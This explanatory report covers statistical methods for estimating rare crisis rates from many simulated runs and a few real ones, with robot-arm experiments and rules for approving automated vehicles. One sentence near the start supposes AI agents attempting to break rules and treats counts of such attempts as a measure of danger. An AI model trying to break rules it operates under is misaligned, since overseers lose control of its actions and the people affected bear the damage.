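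The measure of danger must also extrapolate to the harm that matters. In an example from the National Academies, the data measure how close a car comes to leaving the road. Extrapolating from them gives the rate at which cars leave the road, but not every departure ends in a crash, so researchers still have to estimate how many do. Similarly, a count of AI agents' attempts to break a rule might predict how many attempts succeed, but it would not predict how much damage the successful ones do.

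*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that crash prediction has to learn from near misses, but also says that models based on such substitutes fail on events that are rare or unlike their data. The two claims are compatible if researchers check the mechanism, which they can do by comparing the sequence of events in the few known crises with that in the near misses, and by looking for near misses that lead up to each crisis. A crisis with no matching near misses suggests that the extrapolation leaves out at least one route to disaster.

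### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

Researchers can also use real runs to correct a simulation directly. They repeat a few real tests in the simulator under the same conditions, measure how far the simulated results are off, and apply that correction to a much larger set of simulated runs:

estimate = average of the many simulated runs + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs

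Statisticians call the use of a few real tests to correct a simulated estimate *prediction-powered inference*. Suppose a robot succeeds in 70% of 10,000 simulated runs. In 50 further tests, it succeeds 60% of the time in reality and 72% of the time in matching simulations. The simulator overestimates success by 12 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 58%. Importance sampling makes better use of simulated runs but doesn't correct the simulator's errors.

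Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested the method on a robot arm. They had trained its software to pick up a tomato and put it on a plate, and wanted to know how well it would handle other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Each estimate used 60 objects tested both in reality and in simulation, plus up to 700 tested only in simulation. The extra simulations narrowed the 90% confidence interval for the average score from 0.187 to 0.16. The researchers estimated that this reduced the number of real tests needed for the same precision by over 25%.

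The saving depends on how well the simulation predicts the result of each test. In the tomato experiment, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. For a second robot program, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20%. When the researchers removed one of that program's starting positions, the correlation fell to about zero and the saving disappeared. If real and simulated scores vary equally, the correction only helps when the correlation is above 0.5. Below that, the difference between the two scores varies more than the real score does.

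*Control variates*, an older method, can cope better with a poor simulator:

estimate = average of the real runs + β × (average of all simulated runs − average of the paired simulated runs)

If β is 1, this is essentially the same correction as before. Researchers choose β from the correlation in the paired runs, so a simulator that predicts nothing gets a β near zero and has little influence on the estimate. Badithela and colleagues object that researchers can't reliably estimate the remaining error from only a few pairs, so the confidence interval may be too narrow. In their simulated tests, the interval contained the true value less often as they added simulations.

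### What a correction cannot find

A crisis is much rarer than a dropped tomato, so the real runs may not contain one. Each run is scored 1 if it ends in a crisis and 0 if it does not. If every real run scores 0, subtracting a simulated score from a real one gives either 0 or −1, so the correction can only lower the estimate or leave it unchanged.

Suppose the simulator produces a crisis in 2% of all runs and in 2 of the 100 paired runs, while the 100 real runs contain none. The corrected estimate is zero. The simulated crises may have been false alarms, which the method was right to remove, or possible outcomes that happened not to occur. A true rate of 2% still gives a 13% chance of no crisis in 100 real runs. If the paired runs contained 3 simulated crises instead of 2, the corrected estimate would be −1%, which is impossible.

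Suppose a simulator leaves out the mechanism behind the crisis and never produces one. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, there is a 90% chance that 100 real runs will also contain no crisis. The real and simulated results then match in every pair, so the correction and the estimated crisis rate are both zero. Testers would need about 3,000 real runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crisis.

Measuring how close each encounter came to a crisis can reveal some of these errors earlier than recording only whether a crisis occurred. If the smallest time to collision is 2 seconds in a simulated encounter and 1 second in the real one, the simulator underestimates the danger even though neither encounter ends in a crash. Testers could use such comparisons to correct the simulated rate of near misses and then extrapolate to crashes with extreme value theory, but this would still fail if the crisis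 had a different mechanism from the near misses.

### What regulators ask for

The United Nations has developed a "multi-pillar" method for assessing automated driving. It combines virtual tests with track tests, drives on public roads, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and monitoring after release. The tests draw on a shared catalogue of traffic scenarios. Combining these methods is sensible because each has different weaknesses. A track test uses a real car but can cover only a few situations, while a simulation can cover millions but may model them inaccurately.

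In the European Union, Regulation 2022/1426 sets the rules for approving fully automated vehicles and requires a *credibility assessment* of any simulation that a manufacturer uses as evidence. It has five parts:

- **Capability:** what the simulation can do, and what risks come with relying on it.
- **Accuracy:** how well it reproduces real data.
- **Correctness:** whether its data and algorithms are sound.
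- **Usability:** what training and experience its users need.
- **Fitness for purpose:** whether it suits the assessment and the conditions in which the car will drive.

The manufacturer has to document the simulation's assumptions and limits and compare its results with physical tests. The comparison can expose a wrong braking distance or a badly modelled sensor. But like any comparison with a few real runs, it is limited, because track tests and supervised drives rarely include a real crash, let alone one caused by several automated systems.

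The new UN regulation takes a similar approach. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the regulation on 24 June 2026, and that it requires manufacturers to make a safety case, a structured argument that their systems are acceptably safe. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* adds that manufacturers must use credible test methods, including simulation, and manage safety throughout the system's life.

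In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) calls the regulation a draft, provisionally numbered 185, although headlines have described it as adopted. It will count as adopted, and enter into force, unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying 1958 agreement object within six months, that is, by the end of January 2027. The United States doesn't belong to that agreement, so the regulation would not apply to a meeting between a Waymo and a Tesla in Texas.

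Even where these rules apply, they are poorly suited to interaction between different developers' systems, because approval covers one manufacturer's type of vehicle at a time. A manufacturer could validate its simulated traffic against human drivers and still know little about how its car behaves around a rival's. An authority might object that a simulation without other companies' robotaxis is unfit for a city with many of them, but the manufacturer could not easily add them without those companies' software.

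Testing every combination would also have to be repeated as the systems changed. Ten approved systems make 45 pairs, so if every company updated its software monthly, testing each pair after every update would take 540 tests a year, not counting tests of three systems at once.

Monitoring after release may be more practical, because it happens where the fleets already meet. One company's record of a near miss shows what its own software predicted and did, but only the outward movements of the other car. If both companies had to report the encounter, an authority could match the two records and compare each company's simulation of the other's car with what that car did.
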